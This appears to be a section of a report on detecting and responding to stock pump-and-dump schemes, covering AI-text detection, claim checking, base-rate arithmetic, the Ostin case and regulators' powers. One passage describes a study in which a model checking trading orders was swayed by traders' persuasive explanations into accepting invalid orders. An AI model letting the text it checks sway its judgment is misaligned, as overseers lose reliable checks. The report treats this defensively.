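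Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor way to find false announcements, because honest companies also draft press releases with language models. Suppose an exchange checks 1,000 announcements, of which 10 are false, and fraudsters used AI to write nine of those 10. The detector's usefulness depends on how many of the other 990 were also written with AI.

| Honest announcements written with AI | Announcements flagged | False ones among them | Precision |
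|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 30% | 306 | 9 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 900 | 9 | 1% |

In the last row, the precision is 1%, the same as the exchange would get by picking announcements at random. The detector correctly identifies who wrote each text, but honest and false announcements share the feature it measures, so that feature cannot separate them. The same reasoning applies to good grammar, an enthusiastic tone and mentions of a rising price.

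People can also forge announcements without AI. A person wrote the fake Emulex release of 2000, so an analyst who trusted it because a detector correctly classified it as human writing would have been badly misled.

Evidence that a model wrote a message is more informative when it contradicts something the sender has said. If a supposed adviser claims to answer every member personally, but hundreds of their replies all appear to come from a model, the adviser has probably lied. If twenty accounts suddenly switch to AI-written posts in the same week, one person may run them all, though a popular new app could also cause the switch. In both cases, the detector's result needs support from other evidence.

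### Checking the claim

An exchange can check a claim that Zorvex has won a battery contract without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. An automated check would first extract the verifiable facts: the parties, the amount, the date and any licence or approval. It would then search for these in records that the sender does not control, such as the named customer's own announcements, company filings and official registers, and label each fact as confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. Confirming that Zorvex issued the announcement would not replace this check, because a genuine company can lie.

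Checking several of the false documents described earlier against outside sources would have raised questions about them. Reuters found no earlier filings by Fitbit's supposed bidder. According to the SEC, the sham advisory firms of 2026 named auditors that appear in no public register. Walmart had announced nothing about Litecoin. Better writing would not have helped the forgers pass these checks, because none of them depends on style.

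Language models can quickly extract the coin and the exchange from a pump announcement. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested several methods on 420 announcements. A program that looked for matches in a list of more than 12,000 tickers got none of the coins right, partly because some tickers, such as FOR and AT, are also ordinary words. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the coin and the exchange right in 91% of cases and took about 14 seconds per announcement. GPT-4.1 got both right in 90% and took about two seconds. Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better.

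Some of the remaining errors involved similar names, such as Binance and Binance Futures. Confusing two names would be more serious when checking a takeover offer. A program that tolerated small spelling differences might have matched Avon's fake bidder to the real firm with a similar name, so the check should use registration numbers or addresses where they exist.

A model used to check text can also be swayed by that text. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether simulated trading orders complied with a set of rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of 128 invalid orders when given only the rules, the account's position and the order. When it also read the trader's explanation, it wrongly accepted 19. Adding an instruction to check the order explicitly reduced the number to 2. The effects on the other three models were too uncertain to support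 a conclusion.

The result suggests a sensible precaution, although the orders were not press releases. One model could extract the claims from an announcement, and a second could compare them with the records without reading the announcement's persuasive language. If the second model needs the full text, it should have explicit instructions to check every fact.

A search for records of a microcap's claim may most often find nothing. A small private customer might never announce a contract, and a foreign register might be incomplete or hard to search. An honest takeover offer can come from a company formed a month earlier for that purpose. A missing record therefore justifies calling the company but not accusing it. The search should exclude websites that the sender could have created.

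Many promotional posts make no claim that can be checked against a register. For example, a prediction that a stock will triple by Friday is an opinion about the future. A scalper's posts may also contain no false statements. An exchange or regulator can compare them with the scalper's trades only after linking the social media account to a brokerage account.

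## Combining the signals and counting false alarms

Excited investors can produce a burst of posts about a small company, and good news can produce a burst of buying. But when hundreds of near-identical posts recommend a stock while a few early holders sell it to newcomers, the combination is harder to explain innocently. Combining messages with trading records can therefore provide much stronger evidence than either alone and reduce false alarms. This matters because pump-and-dumps are so rare that most of the companies that even a good detector flags will be innocent.

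### Joining posts to trades

The usual method is to build a table with one row for each stock on each day. A row might contain the number of posts that name the stock, the share of those posts that are near-copies, the day's return and the trading volume. Software can then look for rows with unusual values in several columns.

If a promotion goes out at 8 p.m. on Monday and the price jumps on Tuesday morning, joining posts and prices by calendar date puts the two events in different rows. Renault avoided this by starting each day at the 4 p.m. market close. Shorter periods have the same problem. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Pump-and-Dump Schemes in Real-Time* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Bolz and colleagues, grouped Telegram messages into 2,079 cryptocurrency pumps by coin, exchange and the nearest hour. If one channel named the coin at 5:29 and another at 5:31, this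 method could count one pump as two.

Messages can come before or after trades. In open cryptocurrency groups they come first, so Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that reading them can give a warning before the price reacts, whereas an earlier system based on market data needed tens of seconds of abnormal trading. In a ramp-and-dump, the fraudsters' own buying may raise the price before they contact any victims. A system for stocks should therefore look for posts and trades in either order, over several periods ranging from minutes to weeks.

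### AIMM's five components

Neela's AIMM, published in December 2025, is a fully described design for combining posts and trades. Every day it scores each stock from 0 to 1 on each of five components, then adds the scores using fixed weights.

| Component | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Post volume (V) | 0.25 | More Reddit posts that name the stock |
| Tone (T) | 0.15 | More positive language |
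| Bot-like accounts (B) | 0.20 | A larger share of posts from very active accounts |
| Coordination (C) | 0.20 | More pairs of near-identical posts |
| Market (M) | 0.20 | Unusual trading volume or an unusual return, whichever is greater |

Risk = 0.25V + 0.15T + 0.20B + 0.20C + 0.20M

A total below 0.2 means low risk, 0.2 up to 0.5 means medium risk, and anything higher means high risk. By default, AIMM marks a day as suspicious only if the risk is high and at least one feature, such as a price move of more than 5%, is unusual by itself. An analyst can see which components produced the score, which is harder with a neural network.

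The weights can produce the wrong answer in important cases. Suppose a company announces a genuine takeover, and the ratings for post volume, tone and market all reach 1, with no bots or copied posts. The total is 0.60, so AIMM marks an honest company as suspicious. If fraudsters instead run a pump entirely in private chat groups, AIMM may find nothing unusual on Reddit. Even with a market rating of 1, the total is then only 0.20, too low for AIMM to mark the day as suspicious.

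AIMM treats an account as a bot if it scores more than 0.5 points. An account gets 0.7 points for posting more than ten times a day and 0.3 for using fewer than three of Reddit's forums. The 0.3 points are neither enough nor needed to pass the threshold, so the number of forums never affects the result.

### How good the evidence for AIMM is

Neela tested AIMM on 33 labelled days for eight stocks: Apple, Amazon, AMC, BlackBerry, GameStop, Google, Microsoft and Tesla. Three of the days are labelled as manipulation, one each for BlackBerry, GameStop and AMC during the "meme stock" surges of 2021, when Reddit users promoted several well-known companies. None of the eight is a microcap, and many GameStop buyers at the time were sincere, so the test provides little evidence of how well AIMM would detect pump-and-dumps in thinly traded stocks.

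The test uses real prices, but Neela could no longer get Reddit's data for 2021, so the figures for post volume, tone and coordination are artificial. Because they match what published research reported about the meme stocks, they include what researchers learned about those days afterwards.

At the default threshold of 0.5, AIMM flagged none of the three manipulation days. At 0.2, it flagged all three and none of the 30 ordinary days, a result that Neela calls "suspiciously good". Neela also acknowledges knowing about the GameStop episode when choosing the weights and threshold. The nine ordinary days that the paper lists individually are all from 2024, so AIMM may partly have been distinguishing 2021 from 2024.

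Several of the published results also contradict one another. If a threshold of 0.2 separates the two groups perfectly, the AUC must be 1, but Neela reports 0.99, and a range of 0.71 to 0.74 elsewhere. The three manipulation days are listed with scores of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46, yet a threshold of 0.3 supposedly catches only one of them. The paper's most striking claim is that AIMM flagged GameStop 22 days before its peak with a score above 0.55, but another passage gives GameStop's highest score that month as 0.45.

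Even without these contradictions, the sample would be too small. At 95% confidence, catching three schemes out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and finding no false alarms in 30 ordinary days is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 10%. Over a million ordinary days, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare events

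The numbers in this example are invented. An exchange with 4,000 stocks has a million stock-days in a year of 250 trading days. Suppose fraudsters are pumping the stock on 100 of those stock-days. A trading alert flags 80% of the pump days and 1% of the other stock-days. The exchange then checks the messages about each flagged stock, which keeps half of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Pump days | Innocent days | Share that are pump days |
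|---|---|---|---|
| All stock-days | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the trading alert | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Also passed by the message check | 40 | 100 | 29% |

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to almost a million innocent days, so more than 99% of the trading alerts are false. Adding the message check raises the precision from under 1% to 29%. The effect is easiest to see in odds:

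odds after = odds before × (D₁ / F₁) × (D₂ / F₂)

D₁ and F₁ are the trading alert's detection and false-alarm rates, and D₂ and F₂ are the shares of true and false alerts that pass the message check. The odds of a pump start at about 1 to 10,000. The trading alert multiplies them by 80 and the message check by 50, which gives 0.4, or 40 true alerts for every 100 false ones. A single alert that caught 80% of pump days would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% to match this precision.

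The exchange now has 140 alerts a year to investigate instead of about 10,000, but it misses half the pump days it had found before. How many schemes it misses depends on why the message check fails. If a scheme lasts five days and the exchange has an independent 40% chance of detecting it each day, the exchange will catch it 92% of the time. But if the messages are all in a private group, the check will fail on all five days.

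A surveillance team that receives too many alerts may be unable to investigate any properly. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a brokerage firm that at times relied on a single employee to review its alerts. The firm's later system generated more than 15 million alerts, and staff closed nearly all of them without meaningful review. Reviewing that many at one minute each would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work. The firm agreed to pay a $1 million fine. The alerts covered several kinds of manipulation, but a badly tuned pump-and-dump detector could cause the same problem.

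For comparison, FINRA's *Key Statistics* reports that in 2024 FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day and sent 1,369 market abuse referrals to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement. That is between five and six referrals per trading day across all types of abuse. A referral takes much more work than an alert, so few alerts can lead to one.

Mahrous and Di Pietro would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a pump, because a person or a more precise model can check the alerts. Their simpler classifier keeps the number of false alarms manageable because it wrongly flags only about 0.3% of ordinary messages. They expect the number to be manageable because announcements make up less than 1% of messages, but that rarity does not help, since false alarms come from the other 99%.

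A larger model is not necessarily a better second check. Mahrous and Di Pietro tried general-purpose language models on the same task and got a balanced accuracy of 0.73, while the simpler classifier's published results imply about 0.94. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent cases that the model leaves alone.

### Why honest news sets off several signals

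Multiplying the odds works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false trading alert doesn't make a false message alert more likely. Real signals aren't independent, because when a small company announces a genuine contract, investors buy the stock, its price and volume rise, and people post about it, often repeating the same headline.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,999 false trading alerts in the example occur on days with honest news, and that 60% of these also pass the message check. That leaves 1,800 false alerts from news days and about 70 from other days. With 40 true alerts, precision falls from 29% to 2%. On average, the message check works as well on ordinary days as before, but it lets through most of the false alerts on news days, when the exchange needs it to filter them out.

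An exchange can reduce false alarms caused by honest news by comparing each stock with similar stocks that also had news, instead of with its own quiet days. It can also choose signals that, unlike heavy buying, honest news does not produce. Examples are a few accounts that recently received very cheap shares doing most of the selling, and official records that contradict a claim in the posts.

### Ostin's warning signs, date by date

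The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) gives enough dates to work out who could have noticed the alleged Ostin scheme, and when. The charges are still unproven.

| Date in 2025 | What anyone could see | What only brokers could see |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Shares near a one-year low, and a discounted share sale with a huge number of warrants | Zhao had directed sales in other Chinese companies around the time their prices crashed |
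| May 12 | A price above $4, and a filing that disclosed the free exchange of warrants for shares | New accounts, large deposits, and three customers selling entire blocks on the same day |
| June | A price that reached $9.40 without significant company news | Continued selling, with most of the proceeds going to Hong Kong |

On April 15, Ostin sold new shares for 55 cents each, 31% below the previous day's close. The accompanying warrants covered more than three times as many shares as the company already had. These are extreme terms, but a struggling company may not be able to get better ones. An exchange could have put the stock on a watch list, but could not reasonably have concluded that anyone was planning a fraud.

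The public evidence was much stronger by May 12. The price was about five times its April 14 close, and the two disclosed deals together showed that the same investors held about 75% of the Class A shares. From the filings and prices, an exchange could have concluded that a few holders now had the means and a strong incentive to dump the stock, but not that they were working together or that anyone was deceiving the buyers.

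Brokers could see more of this, but each saw only part. Three of the four customers itemized in the indictment sold their first blocks on May 12, for a total of almost 1.2 million shares. Two of the blocks contained exactly 363,636 shares, but they were at different brokerage firms, so neither firm could see the match in its own records. FINRA could have compared the sales in the Consolidated Audit Trail about a week later.

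The fourth customer deposited about 7.5 million shares, or about 7% of the class, in two blocks. US law generally requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose the holding publicly. The broker could have checked for that disclosure, though the indictment does not say whether the customer made one.

By late June, the exchange could have concluded that the price urgently needed explaining, although honest enthusiasm can also raise a small stock's price sharply. The two brokerage firms each had two of the four customers. If either firm had compared its two customers' Hong Kong account statements, it would have seen that the balances were nearly identical and had reason to ask whether someone else controlled the accounts.

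Only chat members could see the false identities, the promises of guaranteed returns and the removal of anyone who raised doubts. A law firm's notice on Webull alleges that groups with hundreds of members promised returns of 15–25% a week. If one member had forwarded such messages to the exchange, it would have had the evidence of deception that was missing from the public record.

If the promotion began only on May 11, as the investors' lawsuit alleges, an exchange would have had a price signal more than a week before any promotional messages appeared.

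The day after the crash, Ostin said it knew of no undisclosed matter that would explain the price move (*Ostin Technology Group says no undisclosed matters behind stock move*, 2025). Eleven weeks later, on September 12, Nasdaq halted trading and asked the company for more information (Nasdaq, 2025). The indictment does not include the date when a surveillance system first flagged the stock.

These signs look more conclusive in hindsight because the stock crashed. To judge how useful they would have been, an exchange would need to know how many innocent small companies also sold discounted shares and saw their share price rise sharply without news. Nobody seems to have published that number.

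### Who holds which data

The Ostin evidence was divided because different organizations hold different parts of the record.

| Holder | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Orders on its own market and its contacts with listed companies | Customers' identities and private messages |
| FINRA and the SEC | Orders across US markets, linked by customer | Funding and share deposits, unless they ask the broker |
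| Broker | Its own customers' identities, money, deposits and logins | Other brokers' customers |
| Social media platform | Advertisements, who paid for them, and links to chat groups | Trades |
| Chat member | Instructions to buy and false claims | Who is selling |

Trading data used to be the main gap, but cross-market surveillance has largely closed it in the United States. In Behavox's undated interview *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, a FINRA official says FINRA receives 99.9% of the data on US-listed shares. About 90% of the alerts discussed there involved more than one exchange, and about 70% more than one broker. The alerts came from surveillance for abusive trading programs and other violations, so the proportions may differ for pump-and-dumps, but they show how much an exchange could miss by looking only at its own market.

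The larger gap now is between trading records and messages. Privacy law restricts what brokers and platforms can share, encryption hides private chats, and many of these organizations are in different countries. A platform may have no reason to connect an advertisement for an investment club with a particular stock, because the organizers may name the stock only in the private group.

Victims can connect the two because they know what they read and what they bought. FINRA's *Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise* describes a significant spike in complaints about such groups since the autumn of 2023. Complaints are valuable evidence but often arrive after the crash, when victims realize they have lost money. Reports from people who joined a group but decided not to buy could arrive much earlier.

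Organizations could also share data that is less sensitive. A platform could send an exchange the ticker symbols in suspicious advertisements and the times the advertisements appeared, without identifying any users. The exchange could then check those stocks for unusual trading. This would have limited value if the advertisements named no stock, but the exchange would not receive people's private conversations.

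### Regulators that monitor both posts and trades

Australia and South Korea have given the fullest descriptions of systems that combine the two kinds of data. ASIC monitors WhatsApp and other services alongside trades, but it does not explain how it gets access to private groups. It might rely on complaints or on staff who join the groups. ASIC does not publish a detection or false-alarm rate, but it cites its 2022 estimate that retail investors were losing A$6.3 million a month in potential pumps, which gives some idea of what better detection could save.

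The Korea Exchange's AI system starts with messages, the reverse of the order in the arithmetic example. The authorities use its scores to choose which stocks to check for suspicious trades. A person also monitors the prices of the stocks it flags, according to The Korea Times (2026). This order could give earlier warnings, but the system would miss pumps whose messages it could not access.

Because the system was trained on stocks that the authorities already suspected, it may also reproduce past investigators' habits, such as a focus on certain industries or types of promotion.

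Korea's two financial regulators and its exchange set up a joint team of investigators at the exchange in July 2025, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC-FSS-KRX Launch Joint Response Team to Root Out Stock Market Manipulation* (2025). For cryptocurrency, The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Coin Trading, No More* describes a system that looks for abnormal trading and searches notices and news for the cause of a sharp price move. It also converts speech in videos to text so that software can search it for illegal promotion. Searching for the cause could remove many false alarms on news days, provided the news is true.

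Hong Kong's SFC launched SENSOR, an AI system that monitors social media, in the third quarter of 2025. Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Joins Global Regulatory Effort Again* (2026) reports that since July 2025 the SFC had asked platforms to look at 33 suspicious posts or accounts, and that the platforms promptly removed over 90% of them. The announcement does not mention a link between SENSOR and trading data. According to a description of the SFC's surveillance work, one team monitors both trading and the media, so its staff may link SENSOR's findings to trading data themselves.

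India monitors posts on a much larger scale but apparently without AI. By the end of February 2026, its securities regulator, SEBI, had referred 133,000 misleading or manipulative items to social media platforms. The finance ministry told parliament in March that SEBI was not using AI tools to track such content, according to TaxGuru's *Misuse of Social Media Platform by Financial Influencers* (2026). SEBI's system for verifying that advertisers are registered could block some fraudulent advertisements. But the ministry described only removing content and did not mention comparing it with trades, and removal alone does not reveal who sold the shares.

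### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs enough innocent cases that are hard to tell apart from fraud. Almost any method will look good if the fraud cases are microcaps that rose 300% and the innocent cases are ordinary trading days for Apple. The innocent cases should include small companies with genuine takeovers, honest fans or legal paid promotion, all from the same period as the frauds.

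A test needs many innocent cases to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a detector flags none of n innocent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. The combined system in the arithmetic example has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Establishing that rate would take about 30,000 independent innocent stock-days with no false alarms, a thousand times as many as Neela used. Neela recommends at least 100 labelled manipulation events of different types, which would make the estimated detection rate much more reliable.

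Researchers should put all the data from one scheme in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could learn a company's name or an organizer's style from one day of a scheme and appear to discover the same scheme the next day. The 2024 cryptocurrency study removed duplicate messages from its test set because organizers reuse the same text across channels. Removing only exact copies would leave reworded messages in the test set.

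The test also has to use only information available at the time. A trade record that arrives six days late cannot support an alert on the first day, and a post that a platform later deleted should still be in the data. Researchers should fix the weights and threshold before they see the results. Neela's design keeps a timestamped log of predictions for this purpose, but the reported test of the log covers days whose labels Neela already had.

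Missed schemes are the hardest to measure. In the arithmetic example, the trading alert misses 20 pump days among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so an investigator who checked 1,000 unflagged days at random would probably find none. Investigators would do better to examine cases just below the threshold closely, and to check the detector's record whenever a complaint or another investigation reveals a scheme. The resulting detection rate would still leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

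Researchers should compare the combined system with one that uses only price and volume, at the same number of alerts per day. If both catch the same schemes, monitoring posts has added cost and intruded on people's privacy for no benefit. The comparison should count whole schemes as well as days, and record how many shares the organizers had left to sell when the alert arrived. An exchange could run the new system silently alongside its existing one for a year and have investigators review alerts from both without knowing which system produced them.

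## What exchanges and regulators can do after an alert

Most alerts are false, so the first responses must do little harm to an honest company. More forceful responses need more evidence and usually take longer. The table lists the main responses available in the United States, roughly from the fastest and mildest to the slowest and most forceful.

| Response | Who can order it | Ground | How long it lasts |
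|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the company | Exchange | Unusual trading or a rumour | Until the company answers |
| Public clarification | Exchange, through its listing rules | A rumour or price move that the company may be able to explain | A single statement |
| Volatility pause | Automatic | The price reaches a preset limit and stays there for 15 seconds | Usually five minutes |
| Trading halt | Exchange that lists the stock | News is coming, or the exchange has asked the company for information | No fixed limit |
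| Warning label | Operator of the market | Suspected promotion or fraud | Until the operator removes it |
| Trading suspension | SEC | The public interest and the protection of investors | Up to ten business days |
| Account freeze | A court, usually at the SEC's request | Evidence of fraud and a risk that the money will disappear | Until the court lifts it |
| Asset seizure | A judge, at prosecutors' request | Probable cause to believe that the money came from a crime | Until the forfeiture case ends |
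| Delisting | Exchange, subject to appeal | The stock fails a listing standard, or the exchange uses its discretion | Permanent, unless the company qualifies again |

### Questions, pauses and warning labels

An exchange usually starts by asking the company whether it knows why its stock is moving. If a rumour seems to be responsible, the exchange can press the company to confirm or deny it publicly. This works best against a specific false claim.

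In October 2026, one such claim stayed online for days. *From $2 to $50 to 17 Cents* (2026), a Financial Poise article, describes how the news site Benzinga reported on Friday, October 9 that the drug company Viatris would acquire WF Holding, a small Nasdaq-listed maker of fibreglass tanks in Malaysia. Viatris had agreed to buy a different company. WF Holding's shares rose from about $2 to $50.60 by Monday, then closed at 17.5 cents on Wednesday after the company announced an $18 million share sale. Benzinga still had not corrected its report on Thursday.

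A prompt denial would have removed a false reason to buy while the stock was still below $4, although the timing does not prove that Benzinga's report caused the rise. The article does not suggest that Benzinga meant to move the price. Denials are less useful against a chat group, because the organizers can tell members that the company is keeping an upcoming deal secret.

Volatility pauses are automatic and based on price limits. Each limit is a set percentage away from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most small listed stocks, that percentage is 10% if the stock closed above $3 the day before, and 20% if it closed between 75 cents and $3. The limits are wider at certain times of day.

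These pauses slow a pump but do not stop it. A stock that closed at $1 and rises by 20% before each pause can still reach $7.43 within an hour, after 11 pauses. A pause is also not evidence of wrongdoing. *Wendy's stock surged so much that trading was halted multiple times* (Viviani, 2026) describes repeated halts in the shares of the well-known fast-food chain on one day in June 2026.

A market operator can label a stock to warn investors about a suspected problem without preventing them from selling. OTC Markets Group, which runs the main quotation system for US over-the-counter stocks, marks some of these stocks "Caveat Emptor", Latin for "buyer beware". The Korea Exchange issues investment warnings for stocks whose prices have risen unusually fast.

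Labels may do little to deter someone who trusts a supposed adviser more than the exchange. They could also attract gamblers, as stock spam apparently did even when it disclosed that the sender would be selling.

### Trading halts and the SEC's suspensions

The SEC can suspend trading in exchange-listed stocks, and it has recently done so much more often. Between late September 2025 and early February 2026, it suspended trading in 14 small foreign companies listed on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange (Securities Lawyer 101, *Latest SEC trading suspensions should be a wake up call*, 2026).

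The law firm Cooley's *What foreign issuers should know about SEC trading suspensions* (2026) reports that all 14 companies had their headquarters in Asia and had gone public within the previous two years. Each raised $5 million to $15 million, and 13 sold their shares at $4. The stock of one, Charming Medical, rose from $4 to $29.36 within ten days of its offering.

The SEC gave nearly the same reason each time: unknown people on social media had recommended the stock, apparently to inflate its price and trading volume. In its order on Robot Consulting, a Japanese company, the SEC added that these people had asked investors for screenshots of their trades. Promoters allegedly made the same demand in the Ostin chat groups. The orders do not accuse the companies of taking part, and all 14 have denied any involvement.

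A short suspension can turn into a long halt, as it did for QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company. Its shares traded between $1 and $4 for a year after its offering. They then jumped to $207 and fell to $71 within a week, according to Cooley. QMMM had announced plans for a $100 million cryptocurrency reserve on September 9, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Halts Trading in Firm That Rose 959% on Crypto Plan* (2025) reports that the price was still 959% above its level before that announcement when the SEC suspended trading.

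The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* (2025) lists the suspension as lasting from September 29 to October 10, or ten business days. Nasdaq then halted the stock on October 11, a Saturday, so holders had no chance to sell in between. Nasdaq can impose such a halt when it asks a company for information about whether it meets the listing requirements, and can keep it in place until satisfied with the answers. Another of the 14, Empro Group, disclosed that it had received an information request, according to *SEC suspends trading of Empro Group shares* (2025).

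Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) describes the same sequence at nearly all the companies. As of April 27, 2026, none of the 14 had resumed trading, so there were no later market prices to show what the shares were worth without the promotion.

The SEC suspended some stocks while they were still climbing. Smart Digital Group, however, had already fallen 88% on September 26, according to BriefGlance's *SEC Probes Smart Digital Group for Alleged Market Manipulation*, when the SEC issued its suspension order that day. Suspending a stock while it is rising can leave the organizers with unsold shares. After a collapse, a suspension mainly protects people who might otherwise buy the stock hoping for a rebound.

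### Freezing the money and delisting the stock

An account freeze affects suspected sellers and lets other investors keep trading. In the United States, the SEC normally has to ask a court for a freeze, as it did in the Avon case. Hong Kong's SFC can act faster because it can order brokers, without going to court, not to release or trade the assets in particular accounts.

Freezes and seizures work only if the authorities reach the money before it leaves the country. In the Ostin case, US authorities seized only about 9% of the alleged proceeds. Penalties come even later. In 2026, British Columbia's securities regulator imposed market restrictions and millions of dollars in penalties over a pump-and-dump (BCSC, 2026), but imposing a penalty does not guarantee that the authorities will collect it.

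Delisting removes the stock from the exchange. Nasdaq long believed that manipulation by outsiders was not grounds for delisting a company, so in February 2026 it proposed a rule to allow it. The SEC's order approving the rule, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Noticing of Filing* (2026), took effect on June 3. Nasdaq can use the rule only after an SEC suspension. It must consider all relevant circumstances, including the public float, social media activity, recent discounted share sales, and whether company news explains the trading.

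Two weeks later, Nasdaq (2026) announced that it would delist QMMM unless the company appealed, and QMMM said it would appeal. Nasdaq had cited QMMM's late annual report as a separate reason for delisting. In July, Platinum Analytics (2026), a Singapore software company whose stock the SEC had suspended from trading the previous October, announced that it too had received a delisting notice and would appeal.

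Once a stock leaves Nasdaq, it may be able to trade over the counter. Holders might then be able to sell, but probably to fewer buyers and in a market with weaker disclosure rules.

### Larger floats and the power to refuse a listing

Exchanges can also make new listings harder to manipulate. According to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Enacts New Rule To Delist Companies Following An SEC Trading Suspension* (2026), Nasdaq has raised the minimum value of the public float from $5 million to $15 million for companies that qualify for listing based on their income. A company going public can now count only the shares it sells in the offering toward this minimum, and not existing holders' shares that it has registered for resale, which might all belong to a few people.

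The higher minimum would affect a group that wanted to control three quarters of the float of a company that went public at $4 a share.

| | $5 million float | $15 million float |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the float | 1,250,000 | 3,750,000 |
| Cost of three quarters at the offering price | $3.75 million | $11.25 million |
| Shares left to other investors | 312,500 | 937,500 |

The group needs three times as much money. Other investors also have three times as many shares they could sell as the price rises, so the group's promotion has to attract enough buyers for those shares as well as the group's own. The 14 suspended companies each raised at most $15 million, so a rule like this would have required most of them to sell more shares if they had listed under the income standard.

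Companies can get around a minimum float requirement in two ways. If a company's insiders are part of the scheme, nominee accounts can buy shares in the offering, and the group may be able to get much of that money back because it controls the company. A company can also meet the minimum honestly and later sell a huge number of cheap shares to a few investors, as in the Ostin case. A minimum float at listing doesn't prevent such sales, although Nasdaq can now consider them when deciding whether to delist a suspended company.

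Nasdaq has also raised its standards for companies based in China, and the New York Stock Exchange has proposed stricter standards for new listings. In December 2025 Nasdaq gained an explicit power to refuse to list a company that meets every numerical standard but whose stock seems easy to manipulate. It can consider the record of the company's underwriters, brokers, auditors and lawyers. This could help if the same advisers keep appearing in suspected schemes, but it could also penalize a company for what its advisers' other clients did.

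The SEC thinks Nasdaq should have used its existing discretion sooner. On December 4, 2026, it announced that Nasdaq would pay $8 million to settle charges over its reviews of microcap offerings between January 2024 and December 2025. According to *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules* (Tommy, 2026), Nasdaq approved all 55 applicants it had rated as highly likely to have volatile trading soon after listing, and 51 of them went public. The SEC found that Nasdaq had not treated certain warning signs as possible grounds for refusal, including information from FINRA about links between investors in the offerings and alleged manipulation.

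Nasdaq did not admit wrongdoing. It described the dispute as a difference of opinion about how much discretion its rules gave it (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026, *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges*). This is consistent with its statement in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) that its older rule did not let it refuse a company because outsiders might manipulate the stock. The settlement does not show how well Nasdaq's ratings predicted manipulation, because the ratings were for volatility and the SEC did not report how many of the 51 stocks later proved volatile.

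There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures work. The SEC had suspended 14 companies by early February 2026, and the total had not changed by late April. The crackdown may have deterred fraudsters, or the SEC may only have been suspending fewer stocks. Stricter rules for new listings may also miss the many suspected schemes that happen months after an offering. A useful study would compare companies just above and just below the new minimum float, and count how many stocks in each group later rose sharply and collapsed without news.

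### Investors trapped by a halt

A halt prevents victims from selling, and some may blame the exchange for their losses, but most of the loss usually occurs before the halt. If victims paid $5 a share for 800,000 shares that are really worth 50 cents each, they have already lost $3.6 million. A victim who sells at $5 avoids the loss only by passing it to the next buyer. If the organizers still hold a million shares and the promotion keeps the price at $5, continued trading would let them take another $5 million from new buyers.

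This is a strong argument for an early halt but a weaker one for a halt that lasts months. Once the organizers have sold everything, the victims would be better off if they could recover their 50 cents. The SEC records that several individual investors wrote to it to object to Nasdaq's delisting rule or express concern about a suspended stock. An exchange could reduce the harm by setting a date to decide whether to reopen the stock with a prominent warning or start delisting it.

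Investors are also trying to recover their losses in court. In a class action over Magnitude International, a Singapore company whose stock the SEC suspended from trading in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that the company, its underwriter, its auditor and its registered agent took it public in a way that made manipulation possible. The stock had tripled in eight trading sessions before the suspension, and the plaintiff says the halts left investors with effectively worthless shares (Romero, 2026, *Investor Sues Magnitude IPO Gatekeepers Over Alleged Pump-and-Dump*). Charming Medical and Smart Digital face similar suits. None of these allegations is proven. Suing a company also puts some of the cost on its remaining shareholders.

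### Honest companies and false alarms

Under Nasdaq's delisting rule, a company can lose its listing because of what strangers do. The Small Public Company Coalition, which represents small listed companies, told the SEC that the rule "punishes the victim". Other critics worried that a competitor could promote a company's stock to get it suspended.

Nasdaq replied that suspensions are too rare for a competitor to count on one, and that it would judge each case on its facts. It also argued that if outsiders can manipulate a stock, it may not have enough investors or trading to belong on the exchange, whoever is to blame. The SEC agreed.

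Nasdaq's argument about trading is reasonable because an exchange listing reassures future buyers, who need protection even if the company is innocent. But the same argument could apply to almost any thinly traded stock. The requirement for a prior SEC suspension is therefore the main thing that separates a company facing delisting from hundreds of others that would be just as easy to manipulate.

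Companies can appeal a delisting to an independent panel, then to a Nasdaq council and finally to the SEC. The SEC considers this process fair partly because a company stays listed during its appeal. But staying listed does little for QMMM's shareholders, because the stock remains halted until the appeal ends.

Challenging the SEC's original suspension can also be slow. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reports that the SEC recently refused to end a penny-stock company's suspension, in place since the pandemic. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the decision but wrote that suspended companies can take their case directly to a federal appeals court.

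### Small companies shut out of the market

Higher minimums also exclude honest companies that need only a little money. A company with a good use for $6 million may have to sell a larger stake than it wants to, or stay private. Critics told the SEC that a greater risk of delisting would make it harder for small companies to raise money and push trading into less transparent markets. The SEC replied that the benefits of a listing do not outweigh an exchange's duty to maintain its standards.

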